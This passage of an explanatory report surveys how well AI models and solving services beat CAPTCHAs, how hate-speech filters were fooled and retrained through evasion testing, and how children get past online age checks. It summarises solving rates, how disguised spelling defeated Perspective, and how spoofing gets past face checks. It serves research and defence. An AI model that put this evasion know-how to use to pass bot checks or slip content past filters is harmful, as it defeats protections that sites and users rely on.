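| Teoh and colleagues | 2,600 puzzles of 26 types | 60.7% (Halligan) | Not comparable |
| Luo and colleagues | 225 puzzles on interactive pages | 40.0% (agent using o3) | 93.3% |
| *COGNITION* | 18 types, as stored images | 60.7% (GPT-5) | Not tested |
| Wu and colleagues | 1,000 puzzles, weighted by traffic | 49.6% (specially trained model) | Not tested |
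| Song and colleagues | Ten types on clean pages | 90.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | Not tested |
| Ding and colleagues | 125 new spatial tasks, three versions each | 74.1% (GPT-6 Astra) | 94.1% |

A model that does well on a benchmark can still get stuck on a real website. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of one of Anthropic's most capable models trying to find the odd shape out. The model kept rechecking the same images and its own conclusions until the challenge expired. One case can't show how often such failures happen, but it does show that a model can run out of time on a challenge it might eventually have solved.

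### Why do the results disagree?

Some of the variation comes from the software that connects a model to a web page. Wu and colleagues tested Claude 4 Sonnet with two such programs, and its weighted score was 7.8% with one and 23.6% with the other. The first program couldn't select a point inside an image or drag an object, so the model couldn't solve several types of puzzle. The low score was partly due to these limitations, which a developer could fix without improving the model.

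A stored image is easier to handle than a live page. In *COGNITION*, a model only had to name the right answer, and the picture stayed the same while it worked. On a real page, it may also have to operate the controls, notice when a picture changes and finish in time. This difference may help explain why GPT-5 scored 60.7% on puzzles from a collection where Luo and colleagues' best agent had scored 40.0%. GPT-5 was also a newer model.

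Roundtable, a company that builds human-verification systems, ran 75 trials on Google's demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2 for *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of its trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 only 28%. Roundtable found that GPT-5 reasoned for so long, and changed its selections so often, that many challenges timed out. If the trials were divided equally between the models, as the percentages suggest, Claude passed only one more than Gemini.

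Those percentages also can't be compared directly with the scores in the table. Roundtable's 60% is a success rate for whole trials, which could include several challenges, while Halligan's 60.7% is for single puzzles. The models worked through about five images per trial on average. On single challenges, Claude's success rate was 47.1% for fixed grids, 21.2% for grids whose pictures changed after a click, and zero for objects that spread across several squares.

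Unclear instructions can lower a score too. Before using the puzzles from *Open CaptchaWorld*, Ding and colleagues reworded a request to add up the numbers on "all the dice" to specify only the numbers on top. Some earlier failures may therefore have resulted from unclear wording. Wording can't fully explain the failures on dice puzzles, though, because *COGNITION* also clarified its instructions and GPT-5 still solved none of those puzzles in the final experiment.

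### How much do extra tries help?

Most websites offer another puzzle after a wrong answer. If a solver passes each puzzle with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. At Halligan's rate of 60.7%, the chance of failing three times in a row is 0.393<sup>3</sup>, or about 6%, so the solver would get through within three tries about 94% of the time.

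| Success per try | Within two tries | Within three tries | Average tries needed, with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 49% | 5.0 |
| 40% | 64% | 78% | 2.5 |
| 60.7% | 85% | 94% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 1.1 |

By this calculation, a CAPTCHA that stops 60% of attempts gives little protection, because a bot can easily retry and will get past it within three tries 78% of the time. But the calculation assumes that the tries are independent, and it can be badly wrong when the success rate is an average over many puzzle types. Suppose a solver always succeeds on 60% of types and always fails on the rest. Its average success rate is 60%, which would give it a 94% chance of getting into a website within three tries if the tries were independent. But if each website uses a single type, the solver gets into only 60% of them, because retrying doesn't help with a type it can't solve.

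Real models fall between these extremes. Ding and colleagues gave each model three versions of every task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 74.1% of attempts, so it would have solved all three versions of about 41% of tasks if its attempts were independent. It solved all three versions of 58.4%. Its successes were concentrated in certain tasks and its failures in others, so extra tries at the same task would help it less than the formula predicts. People solved all three versions of 84.8% of tasks, close to the 83% expected from independent attempts, so their errors look more like occasional slips.

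*COGNITION* partly avoids this problem by applying the formula to each puzzle type separately. However, it estimated most of its retry results from single attempts and confirmed the method on only some of the tasks. Unlike stored images, a live service can also react to failures, which breaks the independence assumption. The service usually limits the number of tries and chooses the next puzzle. It may also treat a visitor with more suspicion after a run of wrong answers, since that is evidence of a bot. Ousat and colleagues encountered both rate limits and adaptive scoring during their tests. A limit on tries is only as effective as the service's ability to recognise returning visitors.

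Repeated attempts can also help the attacker. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a September 2026 paper on a solver that learns from the puzzles it encounters. The solver reached an overall accuracy of 85.4% across 16 classes of image, and typically learned an unfamiliar class after seeing it once or twice. In a simulated year-long contest, the defender altered the images every month and the solver recovered each time.

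### What do services check besides the puzzle?

Many services now assess the visitor as well as the answer, and some show no puzzle at all. They check for signs that a program is controlling the browser, and how long the browser or account has been in ordinary use. They may also check whether the visitor's network address has a history of abuse, and whether the timing and movement of clicks resemble a person's. reCAPTCHA v3 combines signals like these into its score, while Turnstile, from the internet company Cloudflare, mainly checks the browser.

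The seven solving services that Ousat and colleagues studied all offered to pass reCAPTCHA v3, but they had much more trouble with it than with puzzles. Their success rates ranged from zero to 63% and averaged 23%. The researchers attribute this to solutions produced elsewhere carrying little of the history that reCAPTCHA v3 uses to score a visitor. A puzzle's answer is valid whoever works it out, so a customer can easily buy one.

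Scores don't stop all automated software either. The most successful service passed reCAPTCHA v3 63% of the time and charged $1.80 to $3.00 per 1,000 solutions. Even if it charged for failures, 1,000 passes would cost about $2.90 to $4.80. That could deter a spammer who earns very little per message, but not someone buying scarce tickets. All six services that supported Turnstile passed every trial, so it did no better than a puzzle against them.

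Harder puzzles had some effect on the market. Only two of the seven services would solve puzzles from hCaptcha, another large provider. Both passed the easy version every time. On the hard version, one passed every time and the other passed 58% of the time, with a typical wait of about a minute and a half. Customers don't need to know whether software or people solve the puzzles. Some services solved reCAPTCHA v2 in under 11 seconds, which suggests automation, while others took 40 seconds or more, which would be consistent with human workers.

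For AI agents, the browser and account often mattered more than the model's ability to reason. Manus, a commercial agent, failed all 20 of its trials against every defence. Perplexity's Comet browser refused to complete the login forms because of its safety policy. Other agents passed some checks easily and failed others. Ousat and colleagues also got reCAPTCHA v3 to accept agents that had failed it, without retraining their models. An attacker may be able to acquire or copy any signal that ordinary users can supply.

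Score-based checks such as reCAPTCHA v3 are already widespread. Ousat and colleagues examined the home pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found one of four major CAPTCHA services on 35,786 of them. reCAPTCHA v3 accounted for 67% of these sites, and v2 for 25%. The crawl probably missed many puzzles, because websites often put them on login and sign-up pages, where Wu and colleagues looked. Still, results from a puzzle benchmark are of little use to the owner of a site that relies on a score.

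### Which puzzles are still worth using?

*COGNITION* gives website operators four main recommendations:

- Ask users to click or draw at a precise place in an image, instead of choosing from a few tiles.
- Combine recognition with counting small numbers of objects or simple arithmetic.
- Put several kinds of difficulty into one challenge, such as finding similar objects and selecting them in order.
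- Keep the puzzle manageable for people, test it regularly against new models and replace it when they begin to solve it.

The first recommendation quickly became less useful. Ding and colleagues classified 380 failures by the three strongest models in their study. In none of them did a model identify the target correctly and then click in the wrong place. Misreading the scene caused 57%. Requiring precise clicks may still stop weaker models, but an operator choosing a new design in late 2026 would do better to test spatial understanding.

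That advantage may not last either. Ding and colleagues trained a small model on 55,000 solved examples from their own puzzle generator, and its score rose from 1.6% to 33.1%. It also improved on conventional CAPTCHAs it hadn't trained on, from 56.4% to 73.6% on one benchmark. An attacker wouldn't normally have the vendor's generator or its answers, so learning a new design would probably take longer. But a vendor has to show its puzzles to every visitor, which gives attackers a steady supply of examples.

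Harder puzzles also take time from honest users. People needed an average of 33.1 seconds for the spatial tasks, more than three times the 9.8 seconds that Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues found for visual CAPTCHAs in *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (2010). If a million people each did one such task, they would spend about 9,200 hours in total, and about 59,000 would fail their first attempt at the error rate of the human players. Harder puzzles would still not keep out a solving service with human workers.

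The fourth recommendation, to keep testing and replacing puzzles, is therefore the most durable. Operators can't rely on the previous year's score, and they need to test puzzles against solving services as well as AI models. For a comment form that attracts cheap spam, an easy puzzle with a limit on tries may be enough to make abuse unprofitable. *COGNITION* more broadly advises treating the puzzle as one part of a larger system for detecting abuse, and this advice applies to concert tickets and bank logins, where one success can be worth many dollars.

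## What has testing by evasion done for content filters?

Testing by evasion has helped make content filters harder to fool with disguised spelling. It has done less to stop them from blocking harmless posts that share words with abusive ones. Filters still block many of these posts, whose writers often belong to the groups that the abuse targets. Researchers published most of their test posts, and other developers used them to check and train new filters. None of the studies below found abusers using the test posts, but none looked for this.

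### Early tests of Perspective

In February 2017, Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched Perspective, a free service that scores comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness or unreasonableness likely to drive people out of a discussion. The classifier learned from comments rated by panels of ten people. Anyone could type a sentence into the project's website and see its score.

The website gave outsiders an easy way to test the classifier. That same month, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine insulting sentences from the site and slightly changed how the insulting words were written (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). People could still read them, but the scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. A change that worked in one sentence was likely to work in another.

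The researchers also negated the original sentences, for example to say that someone was not an idiot, and these versions still scored between 65% and 84%. Perspective seemed to react to particular words more than to what a sentence meant. That would explain why it missed insults when it didn't recognise the word and gave high scores to harmless sentences that contained a word it did recognise.

A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors from published research. The six that sorted posts into two classes had F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.86 on the kind of data they were trained on. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed cases. Their scores dropped to between 0.11 and 0.51 on other researchers' data, before anyone had tried to fool them.

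The team then altered hateful posts automatically. Detectors that processed whole words failed completely against at least one type of alteration, while those that processed individual characters got worse but kept working. Training on altered posts restored much of the lost performance in most cases.

Gröndahl and colleagues also retested the altered sentences from 2017 on Perspective. The sentences now scored between 38% and 94%, so Jigsaw had evidently updated the classifier. But a new combination of changes brought all nine below 40%, the range that Perspective labelled as unlikely to be toxic. Adding a swear word to a compliment raised its score from 3% to 82%. The update had done more to correct the scores of the published examples than to reduce the classifier's reliance on particular words.

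Jigsaw later rebuilt the classifier. Its paper *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) cites the work of Gröndahl's team and describes a model that processes text in very small units instead of looking up words in a fixed vocabulary. On artificially misspelled comments, the new model outperformed the existing Perspective and two other models, though all four got worse as the misspelling increased. The new model recovered its full performance after extra training on misspelled comments.

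Jigsaw began using this model in December 2021 for ten additional languages. English wasn't one of them, but developers could try an experimental English version. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested Perspective after Jigsaw had announced the new model and still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language.

Perspective will stay in service until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says there is less demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied it.

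That review also reports that Jigsaw made its improvements by retraining the classifier, but did not number the versions or publish a list of changes. When researchers rescored one well-known collection of prompts with a later version, the number that Perspective labelled toxic fell by 49%. Anyone comparing results from different years could have mistaken a change in the classifier for a change in people's behaviour. After the shutdown nobody will be able to rerun the old tests, so the reviewers have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

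### What did HateCheck find?

Researchers usually test a hate-speech classifier on posts set aside from the collection it learned from. If hateful posts in that collection nearly always contain a slur, a classifier can score well by looking for slurs, and the test won't reveal this. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of short English posts for finding which kinds of post a classifier gets wrong.

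They began with 59 abilities that a good classifier might need. Some came from earlier research, and others from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Most of the interviewees had experienced such hate themselves. Several complained that moderation systems flagged posts that quoted abuse in order to condemn it.

The researchers kept the abilities that they could test with a single piece of text and a clear right answer. They left out humour, for example, because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful. This produced 29 tests, 18 with hateful posts and 11 with harmless ones. Five trained annotators checked each post. The researchers removed any post that fewer than four annotators labelled as intended, along with others made from the same templates, which left 3,728 posts.

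Each harmless post closely resembles a hateful one. "I love immigrants" differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word, so a classifier that flags both is probably reacting to the mention of immigrants. If the collection had contained only hateful posts, a classifier that flagged every slur and every mention of a minority would have scored very well.

The table gives the share of posts that each system classified correctly. Both research models used a language model called BERT but were trained on different collections of tweets. SiftNinja was a commercial filter. The last row is a simple calculation for comparison.

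| Classifier | Hateful posts | Harmless posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First research model | 75.5% | 36.0% | 63.2% |
| Second research model | 65.5% | 48.5% | 60.2% |
| Perspective | 89.5% | 48.2% | 76.6% |
| SiftNinja | 9.0% | 86.6% | 33.2% |
| A program that flags everything | 100% | 0% | 68.8% |

Perspective scored 76.6%, but it wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless posts. About two thirds of the posts are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would be right about two thirds of the time. Both research models did worse than that overall. SiftNinja flagged few posts, so it would suit a platform that wants to remove very little.

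In the individual tests, Perspective correctly passed only 15.6% of posts that quoted hate to denounce it, and 28.4% of posts with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way. It passed only 3.8% of negated statements, such as those saying that no member of a group deserves to die. Perspective had the same trouble with negation in 2017. It did better on hateful posts with altered spelling, catching 68% to 89% of them, depending on the alteration.

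An overall score can also hide how well a filter protects each group. The two research models had almost identical results on ordinary test data. On HateCheck posts that differed only in the group they named, the first model was right 34.9% of the time for women and around 70% of the time for each of the other six groups. The second was right 37.1% of the time for disabled people. A platform that compared only their usual scores would not have known which group each model left less protected.

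HateCheck is better at finding a filter's faults than at certifying that it works. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. Its test posts are also short, artificial and free of context, so a high score doesn't show how well a filter would handle a real argument between strangers.

### How can evasions become training data?

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) used evasion to build a hate speech classifier in *Learning from the Worst*. They first trained a model on 468,928 posts from 11 existing collections. Trained annotators then wrote posts to fool it, some hateful and some harmless. The researchers added all of these posts to the training data, including those that had not fooled the model, and trained a new model for the annotators to attack. They did this for four rounds.

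In the first round, the annotators used their own ideas and saw at once whether each post had fooled the filter. From the second round on, half of the entries were minimal edits that made a hateful post harmless or a harmless post hateful. The annotators also received a list of known weaknesses in round two. In round three they took ideas from real hateful posts, and in round four each studied the abuse aimed at a particular group.

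| Round | Entries | All entries that fooled the model | Harmless entries it rejected | Hateful entries it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 64.6% | 49.2% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 20.5% | 35.1% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 23.7% | 31.7% |

The fall from 54.7% to 27.7% is a rough guide to progress. It may understate the improvement, because the annotators became more skilled and wrote harder posts. But they got no immediate feedback when writing the edited half of each later round, which probably made those entries less effective. The error rate barely changed between the last two rounds. Annotators agreed with one another less in those rounds than in the second, so some of the remaining errors may be on posts whose correct label is debatable.

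The finished dataset has 41,255 entries, of which 54% are hateful. It improved the models' results on HateCheck, an outside test. The first model classified 60% of HateCheck correctly and the fourth 95%, with similar results for hateful and harmless posts.

The second model learned from the first round's posts, most of which were hateful. It caught 91% of the hateful posts in HateCheck but passed only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than the model before it. Training on successful evasions had in effect made the filter stricter. The fourth model passed 93% of the harmless posts, after the researchers had added thousands of pairs in which a small edit changed the correct label. They didn't isolate the effect of these pairs, but it makes sense that a filter needs harmless look-alikes in its training as well as in its tests.

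The gains carried over less well to newer and harder material. On test posts from the fourth round, the first model had an F1 of 0.61 and the fourth had 0.76. HateCheck was also an easier outside test than it seems, because many of the weaknesses it tests were also on the list in round two. Vidgen and colleagues found 21 near-identical sentences in the two collections, too few to explain the improvement, but the similarity in approach may have contributed to it.

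Neither test resembles ordinary traffic. If a filter wrongly blocked 7% of the 999,000 harmless posts in the example from the first section, about 70,000 posts would disappear. Ordinary posts are much easier to classify than HateCheck's look-alikes, so the true number should be far lower, but these tests don't measure it. *HateDay* (2024) is more realistic, with 240,000 annotated tweets sampled at random from a single day across eight languages and four countries. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective performs very poorly at finding hate speech under real-world conditions, but better than academic models.

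### Have newer filters fixed the old faults?

Many platforms are now turning to language models for moderation. A platform can describe its rules in ordinary words and have the model apply them, without collecting thousands of examples first. In principle, such a model should also be better at telling condemnation from abuse.

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports how often three language models failed each HateCheck test. The table compares the results for one of them, Meta's Llama-3, with Perspective's results from December 2020.

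| HateCheck test | Perspective errors | Llama-3 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hate in disguised spelling (two of the five tests) | 26% and 32% | 8% and 6% |
| Harmless negated statements | 96% | 37% |
| Positive statements about a group | 46% | 15% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 72% | 71% |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | 84% | 94% |
| Condemnation that refers to hate | 82% | 80% |

Llama-3 was much harder to fool with disguised spelling and better at handling negation, but no better with reclaimed slurs or posts that condemn hate. The other two models failed 77% and 85% of the tests in which someone quotes hate to condemn it, and both had error rates of 22% to 33% on the two kinds of disguised spelling. HateCheck has been public since 2020, so these models may have been trained on its posts, in which case the real improvement may be smaller than it looks.

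Commercial services had similar faults. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five widely used services with five million queries. All five missed too much implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and blocked too many reclaimed slurs and too much speech opposing hate. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

Most of this evidence concerns English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages, and *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with 13,579 posts that native speakers had checked. The models did worst on slang and also struggled with implicit hate and with replies that oppose hate. Simply translating the English tests isn't enough. Both projects, for example, left out reclaimed slurs because most of their languages have no direct equivalent.

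A multilingual filter can also treat the same harmless statement differently in different languages. Lees and colleagues found that, for the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the rebuilt Perspective was no better than chance at ranking toxic sentences without the word above harmless sentences containing it. They concluded that the filter needed further work to remove the bias.

These studies don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. But a platform that checks millions of posts an hour has good reason to use a smaller, cheaper model, so the results for older and smaller models are still relevant.

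### Coded speech

Filters have more difficulty with hateful posts that contain no recognisably abusive words. In *Learning from the Worst*, openly threatening posts fooled the models 18% of the time, while subtle hostility fooled them 46% of the time. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tested models on 4,745 passages that present a hostile view of a group in the tone of a reasonable argument. Older detectors, general-purpose language models and specialised safety models all caught fewer of these than of openly hateful statements.

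Su and colleagues call such passages policy-compliant because they avoid anything that a platform's rules explicitly forbid. A filter that lets them through may therefore be applying the rules correctly, not making a false accept. To block them, a platform would first have to change its rules. It would then have to distinguish, for example, disguised hatred of immigrants from an ordinary argument about immigration policy, and people would disagree about many cases.

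Coded words are a slightly different problem because they look neutral but carry a hateful meaning. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) reports a surge in such terms, including a common first name. Blocking the name would also block people who have it. The filter has to distinguish the hateful use from the ordinary one, and the post alone may not contain enough information to do that.

Language models can help find such codes. *Cracking the Code* (2025) sorts them into six types and uses these types to improve detection. But the trade-off between detection and false alarms remains. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of coded Chinese reviews, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found the largest share of coded reviews but also wrongly flagged more of the ordinary ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 balanced the two best.

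### Who loses harmless posts when a filter gets stricter?

Perspective's early history suggests how the burden becomes uneven. Jigsaw's own researchers found that it gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains that most of the training comments mentioning race, religion or gender were toxic. Human raters had mostly labelled them correctly, but the classifier learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity. Members of a minority have more reason to use those words about themselves, so they were more exposed to the classifier's mistakes.

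The commercial services in the 2025 audit relied on similar cues and flagged too much content relating to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. These groups are frequent targets of abuse, so a platform may tighten its filter to protect them and end up removing more of what they write.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems on reclaimed slurs. The test used an existing collection of 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by members of the communities concerned. The systems agreed only weakly with the human labels, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Nearly all scored below zero on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

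One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its developers had designed it mainly for conversations between people and AI models. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the other systems, because the annotators judged each post on the assumption that its writer belonged to the community in question, and filters often lack that information. A human moderator who saw only the post might make many of the same mistakes.

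Scores from OpenAI's moderation system indicate more directly what stricter settings would do. The system often gave reclaimed uses fairly high scores for hate or harassment, while it scored many derogatory uses of one of the slurs close to zero. Lowering the threshold would therefore block many more reclaimed uses before it caught those derogatory ones. For these posts at least, the extra false rejects would mainly affect the people the rule is meant to protect.

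Explaining the difference between reclaimed and derogatory language helped some systems. Google's ShieldGemma improved from an F1 of 0.45 to 0.64 when its policy explicitly allowed reclaimed language. But it also gave lower scores to derogatory posts, and Chance and Chang conclude that it had become more lenient without getting better at distinguishing the two. Definitions made two of the general-purpose models less accurate. Two of the moderation systems couldn't take new instructions, so a platform that discovered the problem would have had to replace them or override their decisions.

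An appeal process would help people whose posts a filter wrongly rejects, but they would have to do the extra work. A platform could also count these false rejects separately for each group and language before it changes a threshold. HateCheck shows how to do this for short English posts, and projects such as SEAHateCheck show that doing it in other languages requires local speakers.

### Who has used the published tests?

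Builders and researchers have used shared material. Vidgen's team measured its progress with HateCheck. Jigsaw tested the rebuilt Perspective on HatemojiCheck, a similar collection for hate expressed through emoji. After further training on a companion dataset, the new model classified 90.8% of HatemojiCheck correctly, compared with 87.9% for the best earlier model. This is good evidence that publication helped, because Jigsaw hadn't created the tests itself and ran a service that others used.

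Researchers are also still using the test material years later. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) chose OpenAI's moderation tool partly because of its results on a benchmark that combines HateCheck, the *Learning from the Worst* dataset and several others. Nearly half of the 300 posts in Chance and Chang's audit came from *Learning from the Worst*. A private test might have improved one company's filter, but outsiders couldn't have used it to compare products six years later.

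There is much less evidence of misuse. Vidgen and colleagues considered whether someone might study their data or models to learn what gets past a filter. They thought this was unlikely to matter, since they had reported no weakness that earlier research hadn't already described. Their prediction was reasonable, but nobody has tested it. A proper test would compare how often a disguise appeared on a platform before and after a paper described it, and the platforms hold most of the data needed.

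There is better evidence that people can evade filters without academic help. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes coded wording on social media as developed by communities themselves, and cites 70 examples that earlier researchers had gathered by interviewing content creators. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) gives an example of evasion that is not abuse, in which Chinese activists used wordplay to get past state censorship. In *Learning from the Worst*, the researchers learned from evaders, since the annotators studied hateful forums to make the posts they wrote more realistic.

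So publishing HateCheck probably taught abusers very little. The argument is weaker for material that saves them more work. SoftHateBench is a public collection of hostile passages that many filters miss, and someone could post them unchanged. By contrast, *IYKYK* (2025), a study of how well language models decode extremists' private vocabulary, offers its data and models only to verified researchers on request. Extremists already know their own vocabulary, but they might learn from a public list which words to replace.

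Tests for false rejects are easier to share, because a list of harmless posts that a filter blocks gives a would-be abuser almost nothing to copy. The list is also useful to the filter's owner and to the people whose posts were blocked.

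## How often are age checks beaten, and what makes them harder to beat?

Survey estimates of the share of British children who get round age checks range from 5% to over a third, mostly because the surveys use different definitions of an age check. A typed date of birth is easy to fake. Checks that examine a face or a document are harder to beat, but Ofcom says it has no reliable figure for how often children get round them.

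Two settings make face checks much harder to beat, though neither stops children from using websites that don't check ages. Requiring an estimated age well above the legal minimum stops most children who look older than they are. Liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, stops many of those who show it a picture of someone else.

### How do the main methods work?

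Facial age estimation uses software trained on photographs of people of known age to estimate a user's age from a selfie. On the pornography services that Ofcom analysed, this method accounted for 68% of completed checks between July and November 2025. The software may misjudge a genuine photo, or the user may wear a disguise to look a few years older. The user may also show the camera a photograph, a recording or a computer-generated character instead of their own face. Security researchers call this kind of deception a presentation attack.

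In photo-ID matching, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and then takes a selfie. Software checks whether the document looks genuine, reads the date of birth and compares the two faces. The date is exact, so a 17-year-old can't pass just by looking older. Users may still get through with a forged document, or with a borrowed one if the face comparison is lenient or accepts a still picture of the document's owner. The method also excludes people who are old enough but have no photo ID.

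Some social media companies infer age from behaviour instead. Users state their age when they join, and a model then looks for signs in their account and activity that the stated age is wrong. The four services in Ofcom's sample that did this said they might ask for a face scan, an ID or another proof when the model's result was uncertain. Most users have to do little, but the evidence takes time to gather, so a child who claims to be an adult may see adult material in the meantime unless the service restricts everyone whose age it hasn't yet established. An account shared by a parent and child would also produce mixed evidence.

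Ofcom tested these models indirectly. It asked the four services how many users they were treating as children, and compared the answers with its own estimates of each service's child users. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's. Part of the gap may arise because Ofcom also counted people who weren't logged in, but it concluded that some services may have missed a significant proportion of their child users. This comparison is weaker evidence than a direct test of the models.

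British law requires some services to use "highly effective" age assurance. Ofcom lists seven methods that can meet this standard for an age limit of 18: facial age estimation, photo-ID matching, and checks that use bank records, credit cards, mobile phone accounts, email addresses or digital identity services. Inferring age from behaviour isn't on the list, and Ofcom wants services to replace or supplement this method unless they can show that it works.

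### How accurate is facial age estimation?

NIST runs a continuing evaluation of age-estimation software, open to developers anywhere. Its main measure is mean absolute error, the average number of years by which an estimate is wrong in either direction. In 2014 the best program had an error of 4.3 years and put 67% of people within five years of their true age.

Newer programs do better. In October 2024, the company Yoti's software had an average error of 1.88 years for people aged 13 to 16, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in NIST's February 2026 update, software from another company, ROC, had the lowest error for South Asian females, 2.5 years. The two figures cover different groups, so the higher one doesn't show that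 the technology got worse.

An average error of two years can still produce many wrong decisions. In a test of identifying 13- to 16-year-olds, the same Yoti program correctly accepted 57% of them and wrongly accepted 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12. The program with the lowest average error also does not always make the fewest false accepts. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* describes another round of results in which Yoti had the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16, but Idemia did best on a measure of false positives. A service choosing a supplier needs the error rates at its own threshold, for the kinds of people who use it.

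Australia's government commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial before banning under-16s from holding social media accounts. The trial's 2025 report concluded that age checks could work privately and effectively, but that no single method suited every service. It also found that face estimates are least dependable for people close to the age limit, who need another way to prove their age.

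NIST's evaluation covers accuracy and computing efficiency. It doesn't show how the software would cope with a child who is trying to fool it.

### What does a challenge age achieve?

British shops that sell alcohol often ask for ID from anyone who looks under 25, although the legal age is 18. Online services can do the same with a challenge age. Anyone whose estimated age is below it must prove their age another way, such as with a passport.

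Suppose the software's age estimates follow a bell curve centred on the person's true age, with a standard deviation of 3 years. That corresponds to a mean absolute error of about 2.4 years, close to the better results in NIST's evaluation. For a person of true age *a* and a threshold *T*, the chance of passing is 1 − Φ((*T* − *a*)/3), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A 17-year-old has about a 37% chance of passing with a threshold of 18, which is 1 − Φ(0.33), and about a 0.4% chance with a threshold of 25, which is 1 − Φ(2.67).

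| Threshold | 17-year-old passes | 20-year-old stopped | 25-year-old stopped | 30-year-old stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 25% | 1% | Almost never |
| 21 | 9% | 63% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 95% | 50% | 5% |

Raising the age threshold from 18 to 25 cuts a 17-year-old's chance of passing by a factor of nearly 100, but almost every 20-year-old and half of 25-year-olds then need a second check.

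The 0.4% is the least certain number in the table, because it depends on how often the software is wrong by eight years or more. Real software may make such errors more often than a bell curve implies, perhaps in poor light or for groups that were scarce in its training data. The 37% is more certain. Unless the software is far more accurate than assumed here, or tends to guess too low, a threshold of 18 will let through many 17-year-olds who take a selfie without trying to cheat.

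A second check costs the service little. Ofcom estimated that its sample of providers typically paid about 6 pence per check, and none paid more than 30 pence. The greater burden is on adults who have to hand over a document, because it could be leaked. In 2025 a breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. A higher challenge age means more adults take this kind of risk.

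Ofcom found that several services nevertheless used face estimation without a challenge age. These included four of the five social media services in its sample that put adult material behind an age check, and several of the four dating services. But all but two of the pornography services that used face estimation applied a challenge age.

In December 2025, 12% of internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the new duties began. They spent an average of one to four hours on each app that month, depending on the app, which suggests that some of them got into the apps. The December figure comes from only 118 teenagers, so it is imprecise.

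Of the users who completed a check, the services later identified fewer than 0.04% as under 18. Either very few children got past the check, or the services rarely noticed those who did. The visits make the second explanation more likely. After Ofcom contacted them, the dating services began to add challenge ages and liveness detection.

### Why doesn't a higher threshold stop spoofing?

A child who shows the camera a picture of a 45-year-old will get an estimate of around 45, which passes whether the threshold is 18 or 25. The check can be beaten this way even if the software estimates the age in the picture perfectly.

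Suppose that 5% of 17-year-olds try a spoof of this kind and that it works half the time. Spoofing then gets 2.5% of all 17-year-olds through. The other 95% take an honest selfie, and with a challenge age of 25, 0.4% of them pass. In total, about 2.9% get through, most of them by spoofing. Raising the challenge age would not reduce the 2.5% who spoof successfully.

Liveness detection addresses this part of the problem by looking for signs that the camera is seeing a living face and not a print, a screen or a recording. The table assumes that it blocks nine in ten of the spoofs that would otherwise have worked, which is an illustrative figure and not a measured rate.

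| Set-up | Pass with an honest selfie | Pass by spoofing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 18, no liveness detection | 35.1% | 2.5% | 37.6% |
| Threshold of 18, with liveness detection | 35.1% | 0.25% | 35.3% |
| Threshold of 25, no liveness detection | 0.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Threshold of 25, with liveness detection | 0.4% | 0.25% | 0.6% |

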